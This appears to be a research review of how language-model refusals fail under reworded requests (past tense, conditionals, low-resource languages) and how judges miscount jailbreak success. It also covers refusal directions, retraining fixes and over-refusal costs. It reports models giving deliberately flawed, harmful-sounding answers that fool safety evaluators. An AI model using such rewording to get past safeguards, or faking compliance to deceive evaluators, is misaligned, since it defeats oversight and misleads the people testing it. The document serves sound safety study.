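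The judge doesn't settle the matter either, because it read the related question and not the seed. Suppose bread were a forbidden subject and the seed were "Give me a recipe for rye bread". If the related question were "What equipment does a rye baker need?" and the model listed a bowl, a tin and an oven, a judge that read the question would count this as a success. A judge that read the seed would not, because the answer isn't a recipe. Some of the successes in the paper are like this. One seed is a request for a Facebook post about a bribery scheme, and the successful question is only about a relative's part in it. The 82% on GPT-4 is therefore not directly comparable with the 78% that random search reached in JailbreakBench, where the judge reads the original request.

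The paraphrases are better evidence for the premise because they stay closer to the seed and are more likely to ask for the same thing. They succeeded for 41% of the seeds on GPT-4 and, under the second experiment's looser standard, for 67% on GPT-4o. These models' refusal training therefore had gaps even near the original requests.

Much stronger evidence came in September 2026 from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing in the same detail, and human annotators confirmed it. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, with reasoning mode off. The model gave a harmful answer at least once for 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct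 ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). Alibaba's Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with counts of 27, 114 and 482.

Karne also had the answers graded against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these (86%), two separate graders both found at least one harmful answer. So for most of these requests, the model did more than answer a milder question.

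The three versions differ in stated purpose as well as wording, however. The indirect ones could include a fictional setting or an innocent pretext, while the blunt ones could state that the act was illegal or that the user wanted to get away with it. If the subject were bread, an indirect request might be "For my novel, how might a character make a rye loaf?" and a blunt one "Tell me how to bake forbidden bread without getting caught." The results therefore combine the effects of both differences. A model that gives some weight to purpose will treat the two kinds of request differently, but it still fails if it answers the indirect one with a usable recipe for something dangerous.

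Smaller changes seem to have much less effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced words that tend to trigger refusals in harmful prompts and tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The substitutions reduced explicit refusals by 8 to 20 percentage points, but the share of harmful answers rose by at most 2.6 points. On the largest model, refusals fell by 7.6 points and harmful answers rose by 0.4 points. When these models stopped refusing, they mostly gave harmless answers. A study that counted every missing refusal as a jailbreak would have reported a far larger effect.

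Wording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces a dataset of harmless requests grouped with their paraphrases, designed to find cases where a model accepts one version and refuses another with nearly the same meaning. A user who gets such a refusal can often rephrase the question and try again, as an attacker does.

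## What counts as a successful jailbreak

An attack can stop a model from refusing without getting anything useful out of it. A success rate can therefore refer to any of four results: the model did not refuse, it stayed on topic, it wrote harmful content, or it wrote something that would help a person do harm. The table shows how these results differ when someone asks the model that declines bread recipes how to make a rye loaf.

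| Answer | Not a refusal | On topic | Forbidden content | Would produce bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with bread recipes." | No | – | No | No |
| Advice on polishing a baking tin | Yes | No | No | No |
| A short history of rye farming | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A recipe that leaves out the water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A working recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of these five answers would count as jailbreaks if the judge looked only for refusals, but only one would count if the judge tested them by baking the bread.

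No single test of success suits all ten JailbreakBench categories. Getting a working answer matters most for requests such as malware, because a program that doesn't run does little damage. It matters less for harassment, because an insulting post can hurt its target even if nothing in it is true.

### Different judges, different rates

Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored their past-tense attack with three judges. The main judge was GPT-4, and the second was Llama-3 70B, prompted with JailbreakBench's instructions. The third was a list of stock refusal phrases from the 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench. Under this method, an answer that contains none of the phrases counts as a successful jailbreak. The last column shows the phrase list's results on the requests before they were reworded.

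| Target model | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Phrase list | Phrase list, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 27% | 9% | 32% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 25% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 47% | 73% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 74% | 51% | 68% | 3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 82% | 41% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 73% | 13% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 56% | 79% | 34% |

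The phrase list can be wrong in both directions. It counted 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two judges counted 1%, presumably because the model declined many of them in words that were not on the list. The list can also count a full answer as a refusal if the answer ends with a warning that contains a listed phrase. This may be why it gave GPT-4o a lower success rate than the GPT-4 judge did.

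The two language-model judges differed by 17 to 42 points, depending on the target model. Llama-3 70B was stricter on every target, but that doesn't mean it was more accurate.

A strict threshold doesn't prevent false positives either. In the April 2024 paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 gave it 10 out of 10, and also read the answers themselves. They found a significant number of false positives on one model, Claude 2.1. In one case, GPT-4 gave full marks to an answer that repeated the outline from the prompt without filling it in. They still reported a 100% success rate for this model, but marked it with a warning.

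Measures of jailbreak success differ most on attacks that change the form of the answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translates the request into languages with little training text, then translates the answer back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a phrase list, the highest of the eight attacks, but 2.7% according to a language-model judge, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

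The 2.7% comes from Qwen3-30B following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024. The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 4 for both convincingness and specificity scores 0.75 and passes, while one rated 4 for convincingness but 2 for specificity scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The formula filters out answers that comply without giving useful detail, but it doesn't measure correctness, so a detailed and convincing recipe that leaves out a necessary ingredient, such as water, could score 1.

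Changing the judge model can affect the measured success rate as much as changing its instructions. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three small models the same yes-or-no question about whether an answer complied with the request. For an improved version of GCG, the success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the gap may come from differences in the attacks.

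Tests on human-labeled answers suggest that both extremes were wrong. Gemma misjudged 38% of plain refusals, and Qwen misjudged 74% of the answers that fulfilled the request. Davis and colleagues propose an indirect test, in which a model receives only the answer and predicts what request it would satisfy. Another query checks whether that prediction matches the original request better than similar decoys. With this test, the gap between judges on the same attack fell from 82 points to 12. The method almost never mistakes a refusal for a jailbreak, but it misses many real jailbreaks because a useful answer doesn't always reveal the exact request.

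### How accurate the judges are

*JailMeter* (2026) includes a set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, produced by eight attacks including the past-tense attack. People labeled only 73 of the answers (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The other 257 were failures that a phrase list might count as successes. The 22% covers all eight attacks together, so the share for past-tense questions could be higher or lower.

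*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used this set to compare six judging methods. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that always answered NO would have agreed 78% of the time. Only 64.7% of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as jailbreaks were labeled as successes, a share known as the judge's precision.

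Mu's percentages imply that the method flagged 85 answers as successes, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed another 18. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the missed successes offset many of the false ones. An overall rate can therefore be plausible even when many individual verdicts are wrong, and the errors may not cancel when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one YES.

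The best method in Mu's comparison was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each. A request for a rye loaf recipe might be split into which flour to use, how much water to add and how long to bake. JADES agreed with the labels 95.2% of the time and wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 93.0% agreement. Mu ran five of the six methods with the same version of Qwen as the judge, so these results compare the methods' instructions and are weaker evidence of how well Llama-3 70B performed with them in 2024.

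*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a much bleaker estimate. It tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time.

These figures apply to a difficult selection of answers. The researchers first ran another judge on all the answers and sent only those it flagged to human labelers, since labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. They then balanced the main comparison so that half the answers were harmful. A judge with near-chance accuracy on these answers may do better on others, but a second automatic judge may add little when the first one's verdict is doubtful. On some requests the judges were nearly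 unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them didn't guarantee a correct verdict.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

According to the GPT-4 judge, a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If every attempt on every request had that chance, the probability of all 20 attempts on a request failing would be 0.43²⁰, or about one in 21 million, and the attack would almost certainly succeed on all 100 requests. It succeeded on 88 because some requests were much harder than others.

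Twenty failed attempts don't prove that a model will always refuse a request. A request with a 5% chance of succeeding per attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, but would fail 100 times in a row less than 1% of the time. The 12 requests that failed on GPT-4o could be a mixture of requests the model always refuses, requests that lose their meaning in the past tense, and requests that needed more attempts.

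The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes, as it did for ReG-QA's thousand questions per seed. If the mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would record at least one false success on 33% of requests with only 20 attempts per request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 answers. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

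This correction is rough because it assumes each request has only one flagged answer. If half of all flagged answers are real successes, a request with one flagged answer has a 50% chance of being a real success, but a request with three has an 87.5% chance if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This problem affects past-tense questions to GPT-4o less than Best-of-N, since more than half of the past-tense requests succeeded on the first attempt.

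Repeating a request can also work without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one attempt per request, the success rate was 0% according to all of their judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% according to the phrase list, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions. In an informal check, one researcher read the answers and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

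An attack that gets 20 attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request sent 20 times. The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 attempts, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a 32% success rate with one attempt. When each attack had up to five attempts, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

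### Answers that are harmful in tone but wrong

An answer can pass every judge described so far and still be useless to the person who asked for it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Lingrui Mei and colleagues (2024) and by Yan and colleagues (2025) showing that many supposed jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions. Its own labels don't measure whether an answer would work, because the labelers rated how far the model complied. Malicious code that would never run could therefore still count as harmful.

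Some newer judges look up facts. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparisons a judge that can search the web and a version of JADES that checks claims against Wikipedia. Such checks can catch errors about public facts, but they are less likely to help with unpublished procedures, where a correct answer would matter most.

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some models also respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains deliberate mistakes. The bread model might give a confident recipe for rye bread with chalk in place of yeast.

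The team first tested which value models would give up when they could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once. The prompt explicitly described this conflict and included examples of three options: refusing, complying, or pretending to comply by giving a false answer. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, chose an option and wrote its response. Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, reports that the team tested more than 80 models and that many of the leading ones preferred pretending to comply. Closely related models differed widely. Grok-3 almost never chose a false answer, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did.

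The researchers found no clear reason for the preference. Neither reasoning ability, the type of safety training, nor a general tendency to lie explained it. More capable models were better at pretending, but not reliably more willing to do it. The correlation between capability and willingness was 0.21 across 41 models, weak enough to be chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write answers that sounded harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed any refusals and gave the rest to eight judges, including HarmBench's classifier and the judges from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. All eight mistook flawed answers for harmful ones, and did so more often when a more capable model had written them. StrongREJECT made this mistake even with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Llama Guard appeared to do best, but only because it also missed many answers that really were harmful.

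A judge that reads only the text would need to know the subject well enough to find the mistake. The team therefore also looked inside three models of about 32 billion parameters, using probes like the one Kwon trained to detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on honest and dishonest statements of the same facts. The probes flagged more than 99% of the false answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

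It is hard to confirm that an answer about a dangerous procedure is wrong, so the researchers also wrote math problems with harmful-sounding themes, which have known answers. The probes could tell correct answers from deliberately wrong ones fairly well in large models but not in small ones. When the researchers pushed one model's internal state away from the direction the probe had learned, deliberate errors fell from about 52% of answers to 5%. That direction therefore affects whether the model gives a false answer, rather than only correlating with it. Outsiders can't run this check on GPT-4o or Claude because it requires the models' weights.

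Success rates from 2024 may include some false answers of this kind, and the judges of that time would probably have missed them. The study can't be used to estimate how many, because its prompts offered pretending as an option in one experiment and ordered it in the other, while the 2024 attacks did neither. The 2024 models were also less capable than the best models of 2026, so their false answers would probably have been less convincing. The problem is likely to be worse in tests of current models.

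### The 2024 conclusions under a stricter measure

The main past-tense finding holds up. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the success rate still rose on all eight models, and on GPT-4o it went from 1% to 65%. If only 64.7% of those successes were real, which is the precision Mu measured for JailbreakBench's instructions on other answers, the GPT-4o rate would still be about 42%. The same calculation gives 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0% for direct requests. Mu's figure may not apply to these answers, but the precision would have to be many times lower for the effect on GPT-4o to disappear.

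With the stricter judge, past-tense requests also still succeeded more often than future-tense requests on every model except R2D2. GPT-4o's success rate was 65% for the past tense and 47% for the future tense, and Claude's was 25% and 1%.

Most of the ranking of models changes with the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2 was the most vulnerable, at 98%, but with Llama-3 70B it came third, behind GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Only the two lowest positions were the same under all three judges, with Llama-3 8B the least vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the next least. The 100% rates in the April 2024 paper show that the attacks worked on nearly everything the team tried, but the exact figure is less certain. With up to 100 attempts per request on Claude, and up to 10,000 search steps elsewhere, a few lenient verdicts could raise a rate from 95% to 100%.

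Addepalli and colleagues convincingly show that models answer many questions close to one they refused. They did not give their judge the original request, so it is less certain that the answers fulfill it.

None of the three papers measured whether an answer would help someone cause harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that many of the answers counted as successful from OpenAI's o1 models were too general to be much use to an attacker. Vague or false answers do little to weaken the 2024 evidence about refusals, because the refusal training still failed, but they do weaken any estimate of danger based on the same percentages. A better estimate would need specialists to check the answers and compare them with what an attacker could already find in a library or through a search engine.

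## Why refusals miss reworded requests, and what retraining shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran different experiments from Addepalli and colleagues, but both teams concluded that refusal training generalizes more narrowly than developers want.

1. The model refuses the direct request.
2. The new wording asks for the same thing.
3. The answer supplies it.
4. Nothing in the new prompt pushes the model to comply.

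If all four are true, the refusals that the model learned cover less than the harm its developers wanted them to cover.

Seven of the eight models in the past-tense experiment rarely gave harmful answers to the direct requests. It is less certain that the reworded requests ask for the same thing, since some past-tense and natural questions ask for less than the original. Karne's matched requests are the best evidence on this point. The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer supplies what the original asked for, but the past-tense effect on GPT-4o is too large to be explained by such errors.

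Past-tense questions and natural questions also meet the condition about pressure. Hand-written prompts, optimized suffixes and prefilling do not, because they make an agreeable answer more likely. Even a model that recognized every request for a bread recipe might continue an agreeable opening written by an attacker. The attack's success would show that pressure can override a refusal, but it would be poor evidence about how many wordings the refusal covers.

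A question such as "How did people bake rye bread in the 2010s?" adds no pressure of this kind. Training rewards models for answering questions, but it also rewards them for following instructions, and the model refused the request when it was phrased as an instruction. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the failure looks like mismatched generalization rather than competing objectives. Karne's indirect requests are a mixed case, because a fictional setting can give the model a reason to comply. Classifying the failure as mismatched generalization also assumes that the company wanted a refusal, which is debatable for some historical questions.

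### Three explanations for the tense gap

The argument shows that a gap exists but not what causes it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that refusal training includes few examples that resemble past-tense requests. They also suggest that a model has different internal representations of the past and present tenses, so learning to refuse requests in one doesn't carry over to the other. To explain why the future tense works less well, they raise a third possibility, that the model has learned to treat the past as harmless.

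These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If the training examples lack variety, other uncommon sentence forms should also get past refusals, whether or not they mention the past. If the model represents past-tense and present-tense requests too differently, a harm detector trained on present-tense requests should fail on past-tense ones. If the model treats the past as harmless, a past-tense question should work much better than the same question in the present tense.

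In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with present-tense questions that was missing from the original study. They had a language model rewrite each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all of which are commands, in seven other grammatical forms. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
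|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 25% |
| Statement | 2% | 30% |
| Passive question | 10% | 8% |
| Present-tense question | 11% | 16% |
| Future-tense question | 12% | 16% |
| Past-tense question | 17% | 17% |
| Noun in place of the verb | 21% | 13% |
| Conditional | 24% | 8% |

Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11%, and a past-tense question raised it to 17%. Most of the effect on this model therefore came from asking a question instead of giving a command, and the remaining six percentage points could be chance. The conditional form worked best, and a conditional sentence doesn't have to mention the past. A learned belief that the past is harmless can't explain these results. It may still matter for other models, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the past tense worked far better than the future tense.

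The same pattern appeared in larger models. Klerings and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters, allowing ten attempts per request. Of the seven forms, the conditional was the most effective on every model. Compared with commands, it raised the attack success rate by 15 points on Tulu-3 70B, the smallest increase, and by 71 points on Apertus 8B, the largest. Picking the best of seven forms could inflate these figures, but only a little, because the same form was best on every model. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families, the larger of the two models showed the larger increase.

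The deeper refusal training that Qi and colleagues proposed did not solve this problem either. It teaches a model to recover after a harmful opening, but here the model has to recognize that it should refuse a request worded as an ordinary question. Question phrasing can also affect refusals in newer models. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of a set of harmful statements but only 8.3% when they were phrased as questions. Restoring the original meaning only partly restored the refusals.

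### Harm remains detectable after rewording

Klerings and colleagues next tested whether changing a request's grammar hides its harm from the model. They trained a probe on the model's internal states to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, then applied it to requests in the other seven forms. It was about 70% accurate on both the commands and the other forms. Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe detected harm only roughly and could have missed a modest weakening of the signal. But if the other forms had hidden the harm completely, its accuracy on them would have fallen towards 50%.

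A stronger result comes from diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states that one such model, LLaDA-8B, produced for 1,024 plainly worded harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones. Past-tense questions succeeded 50.3% of the time against the model alone, but only 8.6% of the time when the classifier could reject a prompt before the model answered. A classifier trained on plain requests could therefore recognize most of the harmful past-tense ones. The effect was smaller on another diffusion model, Dream-7B, where the success rate fell from 9.7% to 6.3%.

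These results are evidence against the idea that the model represents the two tenses so differently that knowledge about harm can't carry over between them. They don't rule out a weaker version, that the model represents the harm in both tenses but also represents the tense, and the tense affects whether it refuses. A probe or classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

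### From detecting harm to refusing

Other researchers have looked for the point inside a model where the information about harm turns into a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The team averaged the states for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

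r = (average state for harmful instructions) − (average state for harmless instructions)

They computed such differences at many places in each model and kept the one that controlled refusals best. To test it, they removed the part of each internal state x that points along r. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new state is:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if a state is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4), with the part at right angles to r̂ unchanged. With this direction removed throughout, the models stopped refusing most of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, while their scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. When the team added r to the states instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

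A single direction therefore strongly controls refusals, but the name "refusal direction" describes only its effect. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. Its control also had limits. When they edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to remove the direction, the jailbreak succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt but 22.6% with Meta's safety prompt.

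Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. They compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Information about harm thus appeared a few tokens before information about whether the model would refuse. Removing the markers also made models refuse much less often.

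Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing its internal state along the harm direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

The team infers that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. But pushing the model towards refusal might just make "No" a more likely answer, which would give the same result. Under the team's LessWrong post of the same title, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing the words of a refusal. The experiment shows that the directions have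 different effects, but it is weaker evidence about whether the judgment of harm changes.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Kwon's probe gave a similar result for prefilling. But *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that ties the two signals together, reports that some jailbreaks can suppress both before the model starts to answer.

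Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions could control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. The directions clearly differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

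Pushing along any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. With the direction for harmful requests removed, models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that lacked information or demanded the impossible.

### The role of commands

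If a model can register harm without refusing, something else must also affect whether it refuses. Klerings and colleagues looked for this other factor in Gemma-2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, ideally with one recognizable meaning each. They searched for features that increased the refusal signal and responded differently to commands and conditionals. One such feature responds to imperative verbs and commands.

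They then strengthened this feature while the model read harmful requests in the other seven forms. The model refused every request it had previously answered, whereas strengthening random features by the same amount produced refusals in 18% of cases. The researchers had selected the feature for its effect on refusal and chosen a strength that pushed the signal past the usual level for refusals, so the 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds. It is more informative that a feature related to grammar could cause these refusals at all.

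Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on their grammatical form. Weakening it in harmful commands stopped the refusal in 23% of cases but produced a harmful answer in only 8%. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harm and grammatical form. The command feature can't be the only grammatical influence, since the model also refused 98% of the harmful requests written as statements.

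Refusals probably miss reworded requests because of the training data. In three public datasets used to train Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, the researchers found far more commands than other sentence forms. A model trained on such data could learn that the requests it should refuse are usually both harmful and phrased as commands. When the researchers retrained a model on more varied sentences, the success rate of the most effective form fell from 85% to 8%, with no loss of general ability. This is good evidence that the range of training examples matters, and it fits the first of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's three explanations better than the other two.

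### Why refusals carry over to other languages

Refusals often carry over from one language to another, and any explanation of the tense gap must account for this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies in which safety training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest that models trained mostly on English represent a concept similarly in every language, so a refusal learned in English applies to a request in German. It seems odd, then, that the same refusal would fail on an English question in the past tense.

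The refusal direction also carries over to other languages. According to Ivanova, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested 14 languages and found that removing a direction computed from English prompts stopped refusals in the others too. Only one of the 14, Yoruba, clearly had few digital resources, and the model's refusals in Yoruba were weak. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore tested Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

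| Language | Harmful requests not refused | After adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The model refused 95% of the requests in English and only 8% in Tajik, although some of the Tajik answers may have been useless, since these figures count every answer that was not a refusal. Refusal training therefore transfers better to some languages than to others. The refusal rate in Belarusian, which is close to Russian, was much closer to the English rate than the rates in Bashkir and Tajik were. Qwen's developers may have trained the model on refusals in several languages, so these results don't show how much refusal carried over from English alone.

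The failure in Tajik seems to have a different cause from the failure in the past tense. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were much less distinct in Tajik than in English, which suggests that it often failed to detect the harm. Adding the English refusal direction stopped about half of the harmful compliance, so the refusal mechanism was at least partly available. By contrast, simple probes could still detect harm in the model's representations of past-tense questions.

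The results of Klerings and colleagues suggest why a model might be more likely to refuse a harmful request in German than the same request reworded as an English question about the past. Translation normally keeps a command as a command, whereas the rewording changes its grammatical form. If refusal depends on both harm and grammatical form, the past-tense question keeps only the harm. This account is an inference from separate studies of different models. A direct test would put the same requests to one model in several languages, both as commands and as past-tense questions, and compare how often it refuses.

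### Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether a developer could close the gap by adding refusals of past-tense requests to the training data. They chose 50 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests at random and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of them, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They then tested the retrained model on the other 50 requests, with 20 past-tense attempts for each.

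Training on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse everything, so the team mixed in ordinary conversations. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of conversations from about 19,300 (2% refusals) to about 900 (30% refusals). They measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
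| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the mix with 2% refusals cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and raised over-refusal by only three percentage points. The mix with 5% refusals stopped the attack on all 50 test requests, but the model then refused more than a fifth of harmless requests. Larger shares of refusals only increased over-refusal. With 50 test requests, success rates of 0% and 2% differ by a single request.

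The first row is not quite comparable with the others. It repeats the main experiment's results, including success rates of 47% and 73% from the other two judges, which are impossible with 50 requests. The figures before retraining therefore seem to cover all 100 requests, and the figures afterwards only the 50 that the team held back. Differences between the two halves are unlikely to explain a fall from 74% to 24%, let alone to zero.

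Because the test requests were new, the model must have learned something that applied to past-tense questions about other harmful subjects, rather than just memorizing which questions to refuse. It may have become better at recognizing harmful requests in the past tense, or it may have learned to refuse any past-tense question on a suspicious topic. The over-refusal test doesn't show which, because it included no set of harmless questions about history.

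The experiment shows that a developer who knows about a gap can close it with a few hundred examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat this as support for their view that the original training lacked such examples. The result fits that view, but examples of refused past-tense questions would also correct a model that had learned to treat questions about the past as harmless. The team also did not report a comparison with a model trained on 394 extra refusals of direct requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the past-tense wording and how much from more practice at refusing.

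The results also don't show whether the retrained model became better at refusing wordings absent from its training, because the team did not report how often future-tense requests, conditionals or natural questions like those of Addepalli and colleagues succeeded against it. Developers can only add examples of forms that someone has thought of. To estimate how well retraining protects against unknown gaps, a tester would have to train a model on some forms and measure how often requests in other forms succeed.

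### How ASGuard repairs the tense failure

Park and colleagues tried to repair the tense failure with less damage, starting from the attention heads they had linked to it. They found those heads by estimating how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the model answering a request in the past tense but refusing it in the present tense.

Keeping only the attention heads that appeared when the attack worked left 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2 9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B. Switching these heads off had lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 to 13 percentage points, so a fix had to do more than remove them.

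The repair, called ASGuard, has two stages. In the first, Park and colleagues adjusted the heads instead of switching them off. Each head produces a list of numbers, and the researchers attached a multiplier to every number in the list:

new output = (h₁ × s₁, h₂ × s₂, …)

Here h₁ and h₂ are numbers the head produces, and s₁ and s₂ are their multipliers. Training adjusted only the multipliers, so that the model became more likely to refuse the past-tense questions. For example, multipliers of 1 and 0.2 would change a head's output from (2, 5) to (2, 1).

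In the second stage, they left the multipliers in place while fine-tuning the rest of the model on refusals of past-tense questions, then removed them. The idea is that if training can't rely on the faulty heads, the model will learn to refuse by a different route and will keep doing so when the heads return to normal.

On Llama, the complete method cut the attack success rate from 42% to 8%. When the researchers repeated their analysis afterwards, ten of the 11 heads no longer appeared among those linked to successful attacks. They also report that one head had become better at telling the tenses apart, with a probe's accuracy rising from 71.88% to 73.44%. Those percentages could come from as few as 64 prompts, in which case the probe would have classified just one more prompt correctly.

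The paper used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests to find the heads, train the repair and measure its success, and it describes no held-out requests. The 8% could therefore be too low for requests the model has never seen. The retraining of GPT-3.5 Turbo is stronger evidence on this point because it used separate requests for training and testing.

### The cost in over-refusal

Park and colleagues measured over-refusal on about 1,000 harmless requests selected because models tend to refuse them. ASGuard more than doubled the Llama model's refusal rate on these requests, from 28.9% to 66.8%. The requests are much harder than those in the GPT-3.5 experiment, so the model wouldn't necessarily refuse two thirds of what people normally ask.

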